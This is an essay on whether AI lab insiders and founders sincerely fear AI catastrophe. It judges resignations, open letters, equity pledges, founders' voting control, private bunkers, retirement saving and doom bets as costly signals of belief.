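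As chief executive, Amodei can make the best case for staying to have influence, and he has the least excuse if nothing changes. He can order a delay to a training run, while Hubinger can only argue for one. Amodei has ordered a six-week delay, about a ninth of the shorter slowdown he said would help. The comparison is a little harsh, because he was asking the whole industry to slow down and could delay only his own company.

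### A letter that the bosses signed

The largest public warning from people still at the labs is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement of July 28, 2026 that asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list that day, when it had 1,134 entries, 867 named and 267 anonymous. The signers included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the total passed 1,200 the next day, and Willison (2026) gives 1,324 by August 2.

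Most employees who signed probably gave up very little, because they were agreeing with their bosses. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company.

The statement is also more modest than its reputation. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that it calls for the ability to slow down, not for a stop or a pause, and that the signers disagree with one another. Among them, Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that the current pace was not yet dangerous and Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were most likely, while Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called building machines smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "insane and suicidal".

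Critics can fairly ask why Edwards-Appell stays while believing this, but the question hardly applies to Hadfield or Kratzer. It is less clear whether it applies to Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage that produces Claude's base models. Joseph wrote that models were doing more of this work every month and that rapid acceleration "might be dangerous for society". Someone who thinks the danger is only possible can reasonably keep the job and call for ways to slow development, but someone who thinks it is likely would need a better reason to stay, since pretraining makes models more capable.

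At least five of the named signers have since left their labs publicly: Coxon, Engels, Chughtai, O'Callahan and Liguori. They make up about 0.6 percent of the 867, though others may have left quietly. Liguori's main objection was to military contracts. All five had first tried speaking from inside their labs, in Coxon's case only six weeks before resigning.

### When speaking from inside is expensive

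An earlier letter carried more risk. The "right to warn" letter of June 2024, which Kokotajlo helped to organize, stated that some signers feared retaliation. Six of the 13 signers withheld their names, The Hill reported. Those six included all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name, and he said he had no particular complaint about his employer.

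The two letters had different targets. The 2024 letter accused companies of silencing their staff and asked them to let employees publish confidential information about risks if internal channels failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought this demand went much too far. He argued that lab employees had always been free to discuss the chance of AI doom in public, with their leaders' support, as long as they kept company secrets. He signed the 2026 letter by name. If Achiam is right, a general warning about extinction carries little risk for an employee, and the risky statements are specific ones about the employer.

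The case of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on OpenAI's superalignment team, fits that pattern if his account is true. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo about OpenAI's weak defenses against espionage, particularly by China, and had shared it with the board after a serious security incident. The company gave him a formal warning and later fired him, officially for leaking information in a planning document he sent to outside researchers. Aschenbrenner said he had removed the confidential parts, and that the company told him the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

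He lost his job in 2024, just before his vesting cliff, with equity worth close to $1 million at stake. OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused.

If the leak was the real reason, his firing isn't evidence of what people risk by raising concerns. If his version is correct, he lost his position over one memo to the board and could get a large sum only if he signed. But the memo concerned theft by a foreign government, so sending it suggests that he cared about security but not that he feared extinction. He didn't choose to be fired, so the evidence of his convictions is the risk he accepted by going over his managers' heads and the money he later turned down.

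Hubinger took a smaller risk in September 2026. He disclosed no secrets, and Amodei had already signed a public warning about the pace of AI. But Hubinger could not be certain how the company would react when he said publicly that Anthropic had no plan, because Amodei did not say that he mostly agreed with Coxon until four days later.

### Telling believers from rationalizers

Sincere insiders and rationalizers both say that they stay to help, so observers need to look for conduct that a rationalizer would avoid, such as announcing in advance what would make staying wrong. For example, an insider might promise to resign if the lab trained a model that its own alignment team had formally opposed. If that happened, a rationalizer would be tempted to decide that circumstances had changed.

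A limit of this kind works only if outsiders can see when someone has crossed it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Amodei's written statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei does think safe AI is possible, so continuing to build is consistent with his stated beliefs. But the condition depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe, so nobody else can tell whether it has been met. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and favors pausing as soon as possible. Pachocki's "much longer" has a similar weakness because it has no date. The pledge that Anthropic removed from its safety charter in February was closer to a real limit, and a skeptic would have predicted its removal.

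O'Callahan came nearer to passing this test than any of them, because he resigned when his published reason for staying no longer held.

Refusing work that makes models more capable is also evidence of sincere belief, especially if it means turning down a promotion or a larger equity grant. But such work is hard to separate from safety work, since a model that follows instructions more reliably is both safer and easier to sell. The refusals happen in private, so an outsider would need a colleague or a document to confirm them.

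Giving pay away addresses the suspicion that a researcher stays for the money. If a researcher earns $1 million at a lab and could earn $200,000 doing safety work elsewhere, giving away $800,000 a year removes the financial reason to stay. A promise to donate later is weaker, because the person can still enjoy the wealth or change their mind. The founders' pledge to give away 80 percent of their equity is also weaker, because the remaining 20 percent could still far exceed what they would have earned elsewhere. Even a researcher who gave up the whole difference would keep the prestige and the interesting work, and might honestly overestimate how much good they were doing.

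Insiders who say they stay to have influence could also name decisions they changed, in the kind of detail Turner gave about his failed campaign at DeepMind. A person who stays for years and cannot name one has a weaker case, but confidentiality rules may prevent an honest insider from describing a launch they delayed.

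## Founding a rival lab in the name of safety

Some insiders who lost confidence in the leading AI lab of their day started another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) all began this way, and their founders all gave safety as a reason. Each lab later became worth billions of dollars, so a cynic could see the founders as the people who profited most from talk of danger. Whether that is fair depends on what the founders gave up to start the labs and what they could expect to gain at the time.

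### What the founders gave up

| Lab | Stated aim | What founders gave up | First funding | Latest valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2015 | AI that benefits humanity, free of the need for profit | Better-paid work elsewhere | $1 billion in pledges | $852 billion (May 2026) |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Reliable, interpretable and steerable AI | Jobs at OpenAI and probably some unvested equity | $124 million | About $1.5 trillion (listing price, November 2026) |
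| SSI, 2024 | Safe superintelligence as its only product | Little known, since Sutskever had already left OpenAI | $1 billion | $32 billion (April 2025) |

Distrust of Google helped create OpenAI. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that if nobody could stop AI, someone other than Google should build it first. Musk's later lawsuit made the email public. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the world and pay its staff like startup employees if the project succeeded. So at least one founder was thinking about large rewards before the lab existed.

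A wish to beat Google could come from fear of what Google would do or from a desire to be in charge. When Musk's case against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman came to trial in 2026, the founders accused one another of wanting to be in charge. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), Musk described himself as the defender of the original safety mission. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to profit from OpenAI, control it, and pass that control on to his children.

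Still, joining OpenAI in 2015 meant turning down money, and as a nonprofit it had no shares to offer. The New York Times found in tax filings that OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million for 2016, and he said he had refused offers several times as large. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* recounts that Brockman left his job as chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. He had been there for about five years, so a first equity grant on the usual four-year schedule would have fully vested. WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake* reports that his early pay at OpenAI included a $10 million stake in Altman's family office, which Musk learned of only when he asked in 2017.

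OpenAI announced $1 billion in commitments at its launch, but Brockman testified that the nonprofit received less than $150 million from donors. The shortfall does not necessarily mean that anyone broke a promise, because the founders had said they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the first few years. But Brockman never paid the $100,000 he had personally promised.

Anthropic's founders had equity to lose when they left OpenAI, though nobody has published how much they forfeited. Dario Amodei told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that he left because he found it unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and wanted to pursue his own with people he trusted. He denied the common claim that they left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. A wish to pursue one's own vision could come from fear of careless development or from wanting to be in charge.

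The safety mission also helped Anthropic raise money. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on extinction risk for years, led the first funding round. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose philanthropy supports AI safety, also invested. A founder with the same skills but no interest in safety would have had a harder time persuading these investors, so Anthropic got their money partly because its founders warned about AI risk.

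SSI's founders took the smallest financial risk. By June 2024 investors were competing to back well-known AI researchers, and SSI raised its first $1 billion within three months, without a product. Sutskever also had OpenAI stock to fall back on, and he still profits if OpenAI does well. He testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). OpenAI was worth roughly a tenth as much when he left, so his stake was probably worth several hundred million dollars when he started SSI.

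### Brockman's $30 billion

Brockman's stake in OpenAI is worth nearly $30 billion, and he told the court that he had never invested his own money in the company, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026). The stake is about 3.5 percent of OpenAI, which is valued at $852 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, treated the sum as proof that Brockman had abandoned the mission for money.

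A fortune in 2026 is poor evidence of what its owner expected years earlier. Brockman received his stake around the time OpenAI created its for-profit arm, several years before ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026) reports his testimony that nothing then suggested OpenAI would ever succeed financially. Most technology startups fail, and observers who look only at the few that became enormous will overestimate how confident their founders were.

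But a person can expect to get nothing and still have a financial reason to act. Suppose, with invented odds, that Brockman thought the stake had a 1 percent chance of reaching $30 billion and would otherwise be worthless. He could have said truthfully that he expected to get nothing, although the stake would have been worth $300 million on average. With odds of 1 in 10,000, the average falls to $3 million, less than two years of Sutskever's pay. Whether money was a serious motive depends on how Brockman judged very small probabilities, and he may not be able to reconstruct that himself.

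Brockman's private journal is better evidence of his motives than his wealth is. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that Musk's lawyers read out in court a line he wrote in 2017, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" People have little reason to pose in a diary, so the entry is good evidence that he wanted to be very rich while working at a nonprofit. It doesn't show that he thought OpenAI would make him that rich, since he was still asking what would.

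It also doesn't show that Brockman was indifferent to the mission. He testified that his pay was "certainly secondary" to it. When Molo asked why he had not donated $29 billion to the OpenAI nonprofit, he answered that he and others had put "blood, sweat, and tears" into the company since Musk left. That is an argument that he earned the money, but it doesn't show what he would give up for safety. He also pointed out that OpenAI's foundation held more than $150 billion in the company, about five times his own stake. The $100,000 he promised but didn't pay is small by comparison, but it counts against him because he could so easily have kept the promise.

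### Danger, profit and ambition

Founding a frontier lab would be a weak signal of sincere concern about AI risk even if nobody had become rich. Someone who believes that AI will soon be extremely powerful has reason both to fear it and to expect whoever builds it to make a great deal of money. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, published in January 2020, showed that language models improve predictably as developers make them larger and train them with more data and computing power. Four of Anthropic's future founders, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, helped write it. Few people had better grounds to worry about where this would lead or to expect to profit from it.

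Ambition also gives people a reason to found a lab, whether or not they believe in AI risk. A founder decides what the lab builds, hires admired colleagues and gets meetings with presidents, and some of these rewards don't depend on the company ever making a profit. In the earlier inequality, the expected reward R can easily be larger than the cost C, in which case a pretender will be as willing to found a lab as a believer.

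Invoking safety also increases the reward for founding a lab. Brockman testified that OpenAI's nonprofit mission had given it the "moral high ground" over competitors such as Google DeepMind. This was useful because OpenAI needed to attract scarce researchers without matching Google's pay. A founder who cared only about winning would have had reason to adopt the same mission.

Fear also stops some people from founding labs. Many who think AI could kill everyone conclude that another competitor would make the race worse, so they campaign, regulate or do research elsewhere. Suppose half of the researchers who say AI could kill everyone mean it, and all of them could raise the money for a lab. If 3 percent of the sincere researchers and 2 percent of the insincere ones founded one, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, so learning that a researcher had founded a lab would raise the chance that they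 were sincere from 50 to 60 percent. These figures are invented, and the ratio could fall below 1 if fear deterred more people than it motivated.

The founders' later treatment of their money can at least test the profit motive.

### Altman's missing equity

Altman long used his lack of equity as evidence of good faith. In May 2023 he told the Senate that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. Quartz (2026) reported during the trial that he had said publicly that he had no stake. Even 1 percent of OpenAI would have been worth about $8.5 billion by then, so he seems to have passed up a very large sum.

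Altman's statement was close to true but incomplete. He had small indirect interests in OpenAI through funds run by Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to lead, and by the venture capital firm Sequoia. OpenAI described these interests as insignificant. He also legally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund until 2024. The company said that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund, but Helen Toner, a former director, complained that he had not told the board about it while presenting himself as financially independent. He could also profit from OpenAI's business partners. He was a major shareholder in Reddit when it licensed its data to OpenAI in May 2024.

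In September 2024, Bloomberg reported talks about giving Altman 7 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth $10.5 billion at the $150 billion valuation then under discussion. Altman told staff there was no plan for a giant stake, while OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, confirmed that the board had discussed paying him in equity. Altman received no equity when OpenAI restructured in October 2025.

Altman probably made a real sacrifice by going without equity, but a reason he gave in 2024 has nothing to do with fear of AI. He said it began with a rule that most of the nonprofit's directors must have no financial interest in the company. If he had taken shares, he could have lost his place among them. He was already rich from other investments, so the money mattered less to him than it would to most people, and having no equity made his testimony to Congress more persuasive. He also remained chief executive,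 the part of the reward an ambitious person would want most. His missing equity is therefore decent evidence that he was not in it mainly for the shares, but very little evidence of whether he thinks AI could cause extinction.

### Pledged money and kept votes

Anthropic's seven co-founders took equity and promised to give most of it away. After the November listing, each owned between 237 million and 241 million shares, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*. Each stake was worth about $20 billion two days after the offering. By December 4, the shares were about 45 percent above the offer price, as Fortune reported, which made each stake worth roughly $29 billion.

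Each founder has pledged 80 percent of this equity to philanthropy, a total of $112 billion at the offer price. The pledges are not binding. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, found that Anthropic told investors the pledges are only expressions of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients still undecided. A founder who fulfilled the pledge in full would still have about $4 billion at the offer price.

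Dario Amodei has begun to fulfill his pledge. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 4.6 million of the shares listed under his name sit in donor-advised funds, accounts whose money can go only to charity. Those shares are a little over 2 percent of what he pledged. He still votes them, but he no longer owns them and cannot take them back. The money can stay in the funds for years before any charity receives it.

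The small total is not yet evidence of bad faith, because the listing agreement limits what the founders can do with their shares for up to a year. The agreement did let each founder sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering, for about $280 million. They sold to the banks at $83 a share, a price set before public trading began, so they were not reacting to the later fall in the share price, though Tangermann's *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) treats the sales as revealing. Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026) puts Dario Amodei's sale at about 1.4 percent of his shares, fewer than he had already given away.

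A better test of the pledge will come about 180 days after the listing, when each founder may sell another 29 percent, worth more than $5 billion per person at the offer price. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), the historian Benjamin Soskis says that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". According to their spokesperson, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so as not to profit from it personally. That was a year before the founders could sell any shares to the public.

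There is some evidence that the founders were interested in charity before they were wealthy. Pollard retells Kaplan's story of a car ride with Dario Amodei, when both were doctoral students, in which they discussed which causes could do the most good. Kaplan told the story in 2025, when it already suited the company's image, but others could have contradicted him.

Even if the founders paid their pledge in full, it would mostly be evidence of something other than fear of extinction. Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay and tied it to the danger of extreme inequality. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, quotes his worry about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Someone certain that AI would be safe could share that worry. The pledge also leaves the founders with a reason to chase profits, and perhaps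 to race other labs, because a higher share price means more money for the causes they care about.

The founders are keeping their power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held through the founders' own company, that carries 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters put to shareholders. The share pays nothing, so its only value is control. A founder can give away 98 percent of their ordinary shares and still have a say in how the special share votes. According to Fortune's October report, this control lapses once fewer than three founders have remained in that company for 90 days.

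The founders did give up one important power, the election of most of the board, to a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. Founders who only wanted control of their company would not have created it. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that it looks designed more for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

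Keeping voting control is consistent with a sincere fear of AI risk, since founders who expect shareholders to demand speed would want the votes to refuse them. Founders who enjoy power would want the same votes, so the two kinds of founder will look alike until caution requires a sacrifice.

### Promises that became expensive

Different acts are costly for different kinds of pretender, so no single sacrifice can rule out every selfish motive.

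| Act by a founder | Would it deter someone who wants money? | Would it deter someone who wants power? |
|---|---|---|
| Giving away shares but keeping the votes | Yes | Hardly |
| Giving real control to an independent body | Somewhat | Yes |
| Holding back a profitable model | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping work to help a safer rival | Yes | Yes |

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any project that shared its values, cared about safety and came close to building AGI before it did. Such a promise could be strong evidence of a founder's priorities, but OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival qualifies, and it still competes with all of them.

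OpenAI's record on other commitments is poor. When it created its for-profit arm, it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with the rest going to the nonprofit. The cap mattered little while the company was small, and OpenAI removed it in its 2025 restructuring, when investors might have reached it. In July 2023 OpenAI also promised Sutskever and Leike's superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received it. These reversals are evidence about the company more than about any one founder, and Sutskever lost out in at least the second.

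Sutskever refused Meta's attempt to buy SSI in 2025. His co-founder Daniel Gross left for Meta soon afterwards, so the two evidently weighed the mission against their other options differently. Refusing was not purely a sacrifice, since Sutskever may have expected SSI to be worth more later. SSI's plan to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence would be a clearer cost, because it means going without revenue for years. But Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the plan might change. If SSI starts selling ordinary AI products because it is running out of money, the original promise will look like one that was easy to make while funding was cheap.

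Anthropic has accepted some costs. According to TIME, it had an early version of Claude ready in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it feared setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took a lead with the public that it has kept. Waiting may have cost Anthropic billions of dollars, but as with Brockman's stake, hindsight is misleading, because nobody knew then how popular a chatbot would be.

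The company had a better idea of what it could lose in February 2026, when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. It had a military contract worth up to $200 million, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models. The contract was small compared with Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of the year, and the publicity sent Claude to the top of Apple's app chart. Anthropic kept its word under pressure, but the dispute was about how governments use AI, and the net cost is hard to work out. Also in February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, the promise most directly related to extinction.

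Before Anthropic's listing, Mowshowitz read its filing as playing down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also read it as ruling out a slowdown unless rivals slowed down too. Prospective shareholders are a difficult audience for a founder who fears the product, but executives who mislead them can be sued, so a founder willing to lose money for safety had good reason to say so plainly in the filing.

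Eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced the six-week delay to the next model. By then each founder had about $20 billion that depended on the share price, so the delay put their own money at risk, and it went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the filing. As far as anyone can tell, it cost them little. The shares rose well above the offer price that week, but index funds had to buy them at the same time, so it is hard to know what investors thought of the delay. The founders have not yet chosen a pause long enough to let a rival overtake Claude, which would reduce both their wealth and their influence.

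## Bunkers, savings and other private precautions

Founders make their promises in front of investors, staff and sometimes a jury, so they could always be acting partly to look good. Some insiders have also prepared privately for disaster, or talked about doing so. A precaution that nobody else knows about can't impress anyone, which could make it better evidence of belief than a resignation or a pledge.

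### When nobody is watching

A secret act brings no attention, esteem or job offers, so the reward in the earlier inequality is about zero and even a small cost deters pretenders. Someone who hides $5,000 of canned food and tells nobody has no reason to buy it unless they think they might need to eat it.

Telling a reporter about a precaution is weaker evidence of sincere belief than taking one, because someone who had never bought any food could tell the same story. Even a person with a full cellar may have stocked it partly to talk about it. A precaution is better evidence if it began years before anyone asked about it, or if someone other than the owner can confirm it. Published cases are also a poor guide to how many insiders take precautions, because they come mainly from people who like discussing them.

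According to *THE BUNKER CLASS* (Stacy, 2026), Wired obtained planning documents for the Hawaii estate of Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta trains AI models. The plans included a 5,000-square-foot underground shelter. Workers on the estate had signed strict nondisclosure agreements. Zuckerberg has called it a "little shelter" and denied that it is a doomsday bunker, according to *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society* (Harrison Dupré, 2025). The secrecy makes it unlikely that he built the shelter for show. But someone that rich might want one because of hurricanes, kidnappers or war, so it is hardly evidence of what he thinks about AI.

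### Shelters and stockpiles

In the best-known remark about an AI bunker, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, reportedly told his team in 2023, "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI." Fortune (2025) took the quotation from *Empire of AI* by the journalist Karen Hao, who interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Hao attributes it to people who were present, so it depends on their memories. These accounts contain no report that OpenAI built the bunker.

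Sutskever's reason was that governments around the world would want such a powerful technology, so the scientists who made it would need protection. A bunker might protect them from people fighting over AGI, but it would do little against an AI capable of killing everyone. He was speaking to colleagues, and the public heard about it only two years later, so marketing doesn't explain the remark very well. But he gave up nothing by making it, and telling a team that governments will fight over its work can raise morale. The remark is decent evidence that he expected AGI to be enormously powerful, and weaker evidence that he expected it to cause extinction.

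In a 2016 New Yorker profile, which SFist (2016) quotes, Sam Altman told people at a startup that he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in Big Sur, California. He described this as an odd hobby, after mentioning that he raced cars and flew planes. He said he was preparing for threats such as a synthetic virus, which he named first because a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu much more contagious. He then mentioned AI that attacks people and nuclear war over scarce resources.

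Antibiotics and gas masks are better suited to a pandemic or a war than to a hostile superintelligence. Harrison Dupré presents the stockpile as a resource for an AI-inflicted armageddon, a narrower purpose than Altman described. Altman was also less alarmed than the list suggests. When Business Insider asked about it, he replied by email that most of his friends probably didn't think the world would end, and that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". A tail risk is an unlikely but extreme outcome.

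Reports differ on when Anthropic employees considered buying remote land as a refuge from an AI catastrophe. Vesti.az's *В Anthropic обсуждали убежище на случай ИИ-катастрофы* (2026), a Russian-language summary of a Wall Street Journal article, says that staff seriously discussed the idea in the company's early days, but that this was a discussion and not a purchase. A Chinese summary by 摩登AI says that early employees are considering it now. In either account, discussing a land purchase costs much less than making one.

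The clearest case of someone planning a shelter out of fear of AI involves a researcher outside the frontier labs. He appears in an older Business Insider article by Rob Price, which 不懂经 republished in Chinese in October 2026. The researcher, whom Price calls Henry, worked at a small safety-focused lab in the San Francisco Bay Area and saw about a 50 percent chance that AI would threaten humanity's survival within a few years. He planned to protect his family from a pathogen designed with AI's help by putting a positive-pressure grow tent behind a stack of professional air filters. Air flows out through any leak in such a tent, which keeps germs from drifting in. He expected to spend less than $10,000, including three years of food, and later decided to buy land and build something more permanent.

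Henry asked for a pseudonym, so he gained no fame from the article. That makes his account more credible, though Price's readers still have only his word for most of it. He also said he gave a third of his income to AI safety nonprofits. If he earned $150,000, that would be $50,000 a year, enough to buy five shelters. The donations are a much larger sacrifice than the tent, and they are meant to prevent the disaster he considers most likely to kill everyone.

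The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) put tech workers' bunkers and resignations over extinction under the same headline. The two are not entirely consistent, because a bunker is useful to someone who expects a disaster with survivors but not to someone certain that AI will kill every human.

### How much worry justifies a shelter

Even a worry about a survivable disaster need not be strong. Suppose a shelter costs 0.1 percent of its owner's wealth and saves the owner's life in half of the disasters it is meant for. Suppose also that the owner values survival at half of their wealth. If p is the chance of such a disaster during the shelter's lifetime, buying it is worthwhile when

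p × 0.5 × 0.5 > 0.001

That is true whenever p is above 0.4 percent, so a person who thinks there is a 99.5 percent chance that nothing will happen should still buy the shelter. The table shows how this break-even probability changes under different assumptions, all invented.

| Case | Cost, as share of wealth | Chance it works | Value of survival | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich owner, survivable disaster | 0.1% | 50% | Half of wealth | 0.4% |
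| Owner values survival more | 0.1% | 50% | 10 times wealth | 0.02% |
| Disaster that few shelters withstand | 0.1% | 1% | Half of wealth | 20% |
| Owner with less money | 5% | 50% | Half of wealth | 20% |

Half of one's wealth is probably too low a value for survival, since many people would give up everything they own to stay alive. The second row may therefore describe a billionaire better than the first, and in that row a negligible amount of worry is enough to justify a shelter. Zuckerberg's estate, including the mansions and treehouses, reportedly cost more than $270 million. If he is worth $200 billion, that is 0.14 percent of his wealth. The last row is closer to Henry's position. If he had $200,000, a $10,000 shelter would be 5 percent of his wealth, so his tent would be better evidence of serious worry than an underground complex in Hawaii.

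Hideaways are also common among very rich people. Stacy writes that Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, told The New Yorker that more than half of his fellow Silicon Valley billionaires had some form of "apocalypse insurance". Hoffman was guessing about people he knew. But if half of the billionaires who don't fear AI have a hideaway, the likelihood ratio can't be higher than 2, even if every billionaire who does fear AI has one. If we started out thinking there was a 50 percent chance that a billionaire feared AI, learning that they owned a hideaway would raise it to 67 percent at most.

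### Spread savings and empty pensions

Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak freely about AI, told Brook Silva-Braga in an interview transcribed by My Money Blog that he had taken the cheaper precaution of dividing his money among three banks. He thought a cyberattack might take down a Canadian bank within ten years, perhaps by selling the shares it held for him, and that the other banks would then take security more seriously. He called dividing his money the first practical thing he had done because he believed that "very scary times are coming".

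Hinton himself says he divides his money among three banks in case one is attacked. If all three are equally likely to be attacked, this doesn't reduce his average loss, but it makes losing everything much less likely. It takes little more than some paperwork, so even a small worry would justify it. It also isn't a precaution against extinction, since savings are useful only if people survive. Dividing the money is consistent with his estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI-driven catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that he believes that estimate.

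Not saving at all seems to match a fear of extinction better. Nate Soares told Fortune that he had not paid into his 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, for a decade. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about AI, and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He left Google long before anyone trained models like today's and has never worked at a frontier lab, so his choice is not evidence about insiders.

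He has kept to his decision for years, and he started when few people would have admired it. It is now well known, and it supports the message of his book. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) discussed it more than a year before Gioino did.

Stopping retirement saving also costs less than it sounds. Someone who skips contributions of $10,000 a year for a decade ends up with about $126,000 less for retirement, assuming a 5 percent annual return after inflation, but has an extra $100,000 to spend in the meantime. They lose only if they live to need the money, whereas Coxon gave up his unvested equity whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous.

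Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI, told Price that he had less money each year than the year before. This could reflect his AI forecast, but he also gave up his OpenAI salary in 2024. He almost certainly kept his OpenAI units, and if he still has them, he may be able to spend his other savings without much risk.

People who expect AI to go wonderfully also have reason to stop saving. *If AI makes us richer, can you afford to save less?* (Varghese, 2026) describes Elon Musk's vision of machines that produce so much, so cheaply, that people need far less money to live. 不懂经 passes on a story, without naming a source, that some young AI researchers have taken up smoking because they expect AI to cure cancer within a few years. Someone who neglects their old age may therefore be either optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

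A simple model shows how far each belief should reduce saving. Suppose a person divides their money between now and retirement, earns no interest, and benefits equally from each doubling of what they spend in either period. If s is the chance that they will live to retire and still need their own savings, the best share to save is

s ÷ (1 + s)

Someone certain to need the money should save half of it. A 10 percent chance of extinction lowers that share only to 47 percent, and a 50 percent chance lowers it to 33 percent. Fear of extinction alone therefore doesn't justify saving nothing unless the person is nearly certain of it. If someone who sees a 50 percent chance of extinction also sees an 80 percent chance that AI will make everyone rich if humanity survives, the chance of needing the money falls to 10 percent and the best share to 9 percent. That further drop comes entirely from hope,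 even though an interview might cover only the fear.

Expecting transformative AI can also be a reason to save more. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models a world in which AI takes over work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI systems. Each household's share of control depends on its wealth when the technology arrives, so people who see it coming have a reason to build up wealth first. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) put the question to readers of LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI. Neither of the first two to reply had stopped. One was being more careful with money than before, and pointed out that someone with an 80 percent chance of dying in two years still needs a plan for the other 20 percent.

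An insider who keeps saving isn't necessarily a hypocrite, and one who stops may have done so out of optimism about AI. To learn which belief led to the decision, a reporter would have to ask what the person expects if AI doesn't kill everyone.

### Betting on the end of the world

A bet could in principle measure belief more precisely, but a pessimist who wins an ordinary bet on the end of the world can't collect. *Betting on bad futures* describes a solution that the economist Garett Jones proposed in 2012. The optimist pays the pessimist up front, and the pessimist can spend the money in the meantime but must repay it with a premium if the world still exists on an agreed date.

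The economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky agreed to pay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control had not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the Earth's surface. If Yudkowsky cared as much about a dollar in 2030 as a dollar in 2017, he would gain on average only if he put the chance of doom above 50 percent, because

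$100 > $200 × (1 − p)

only when p is above 0.5.

That inference is weaker than it looks. In the comments under Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Doubling $100 over 13 years means paying interest of about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at 3 percent above inflation, he would have owed about $147 in 2030 instead of $200, and nothing if the world had ended. A bank loan on those terms would have been a better deal than the bet for a pessimist who only wanted spending money.

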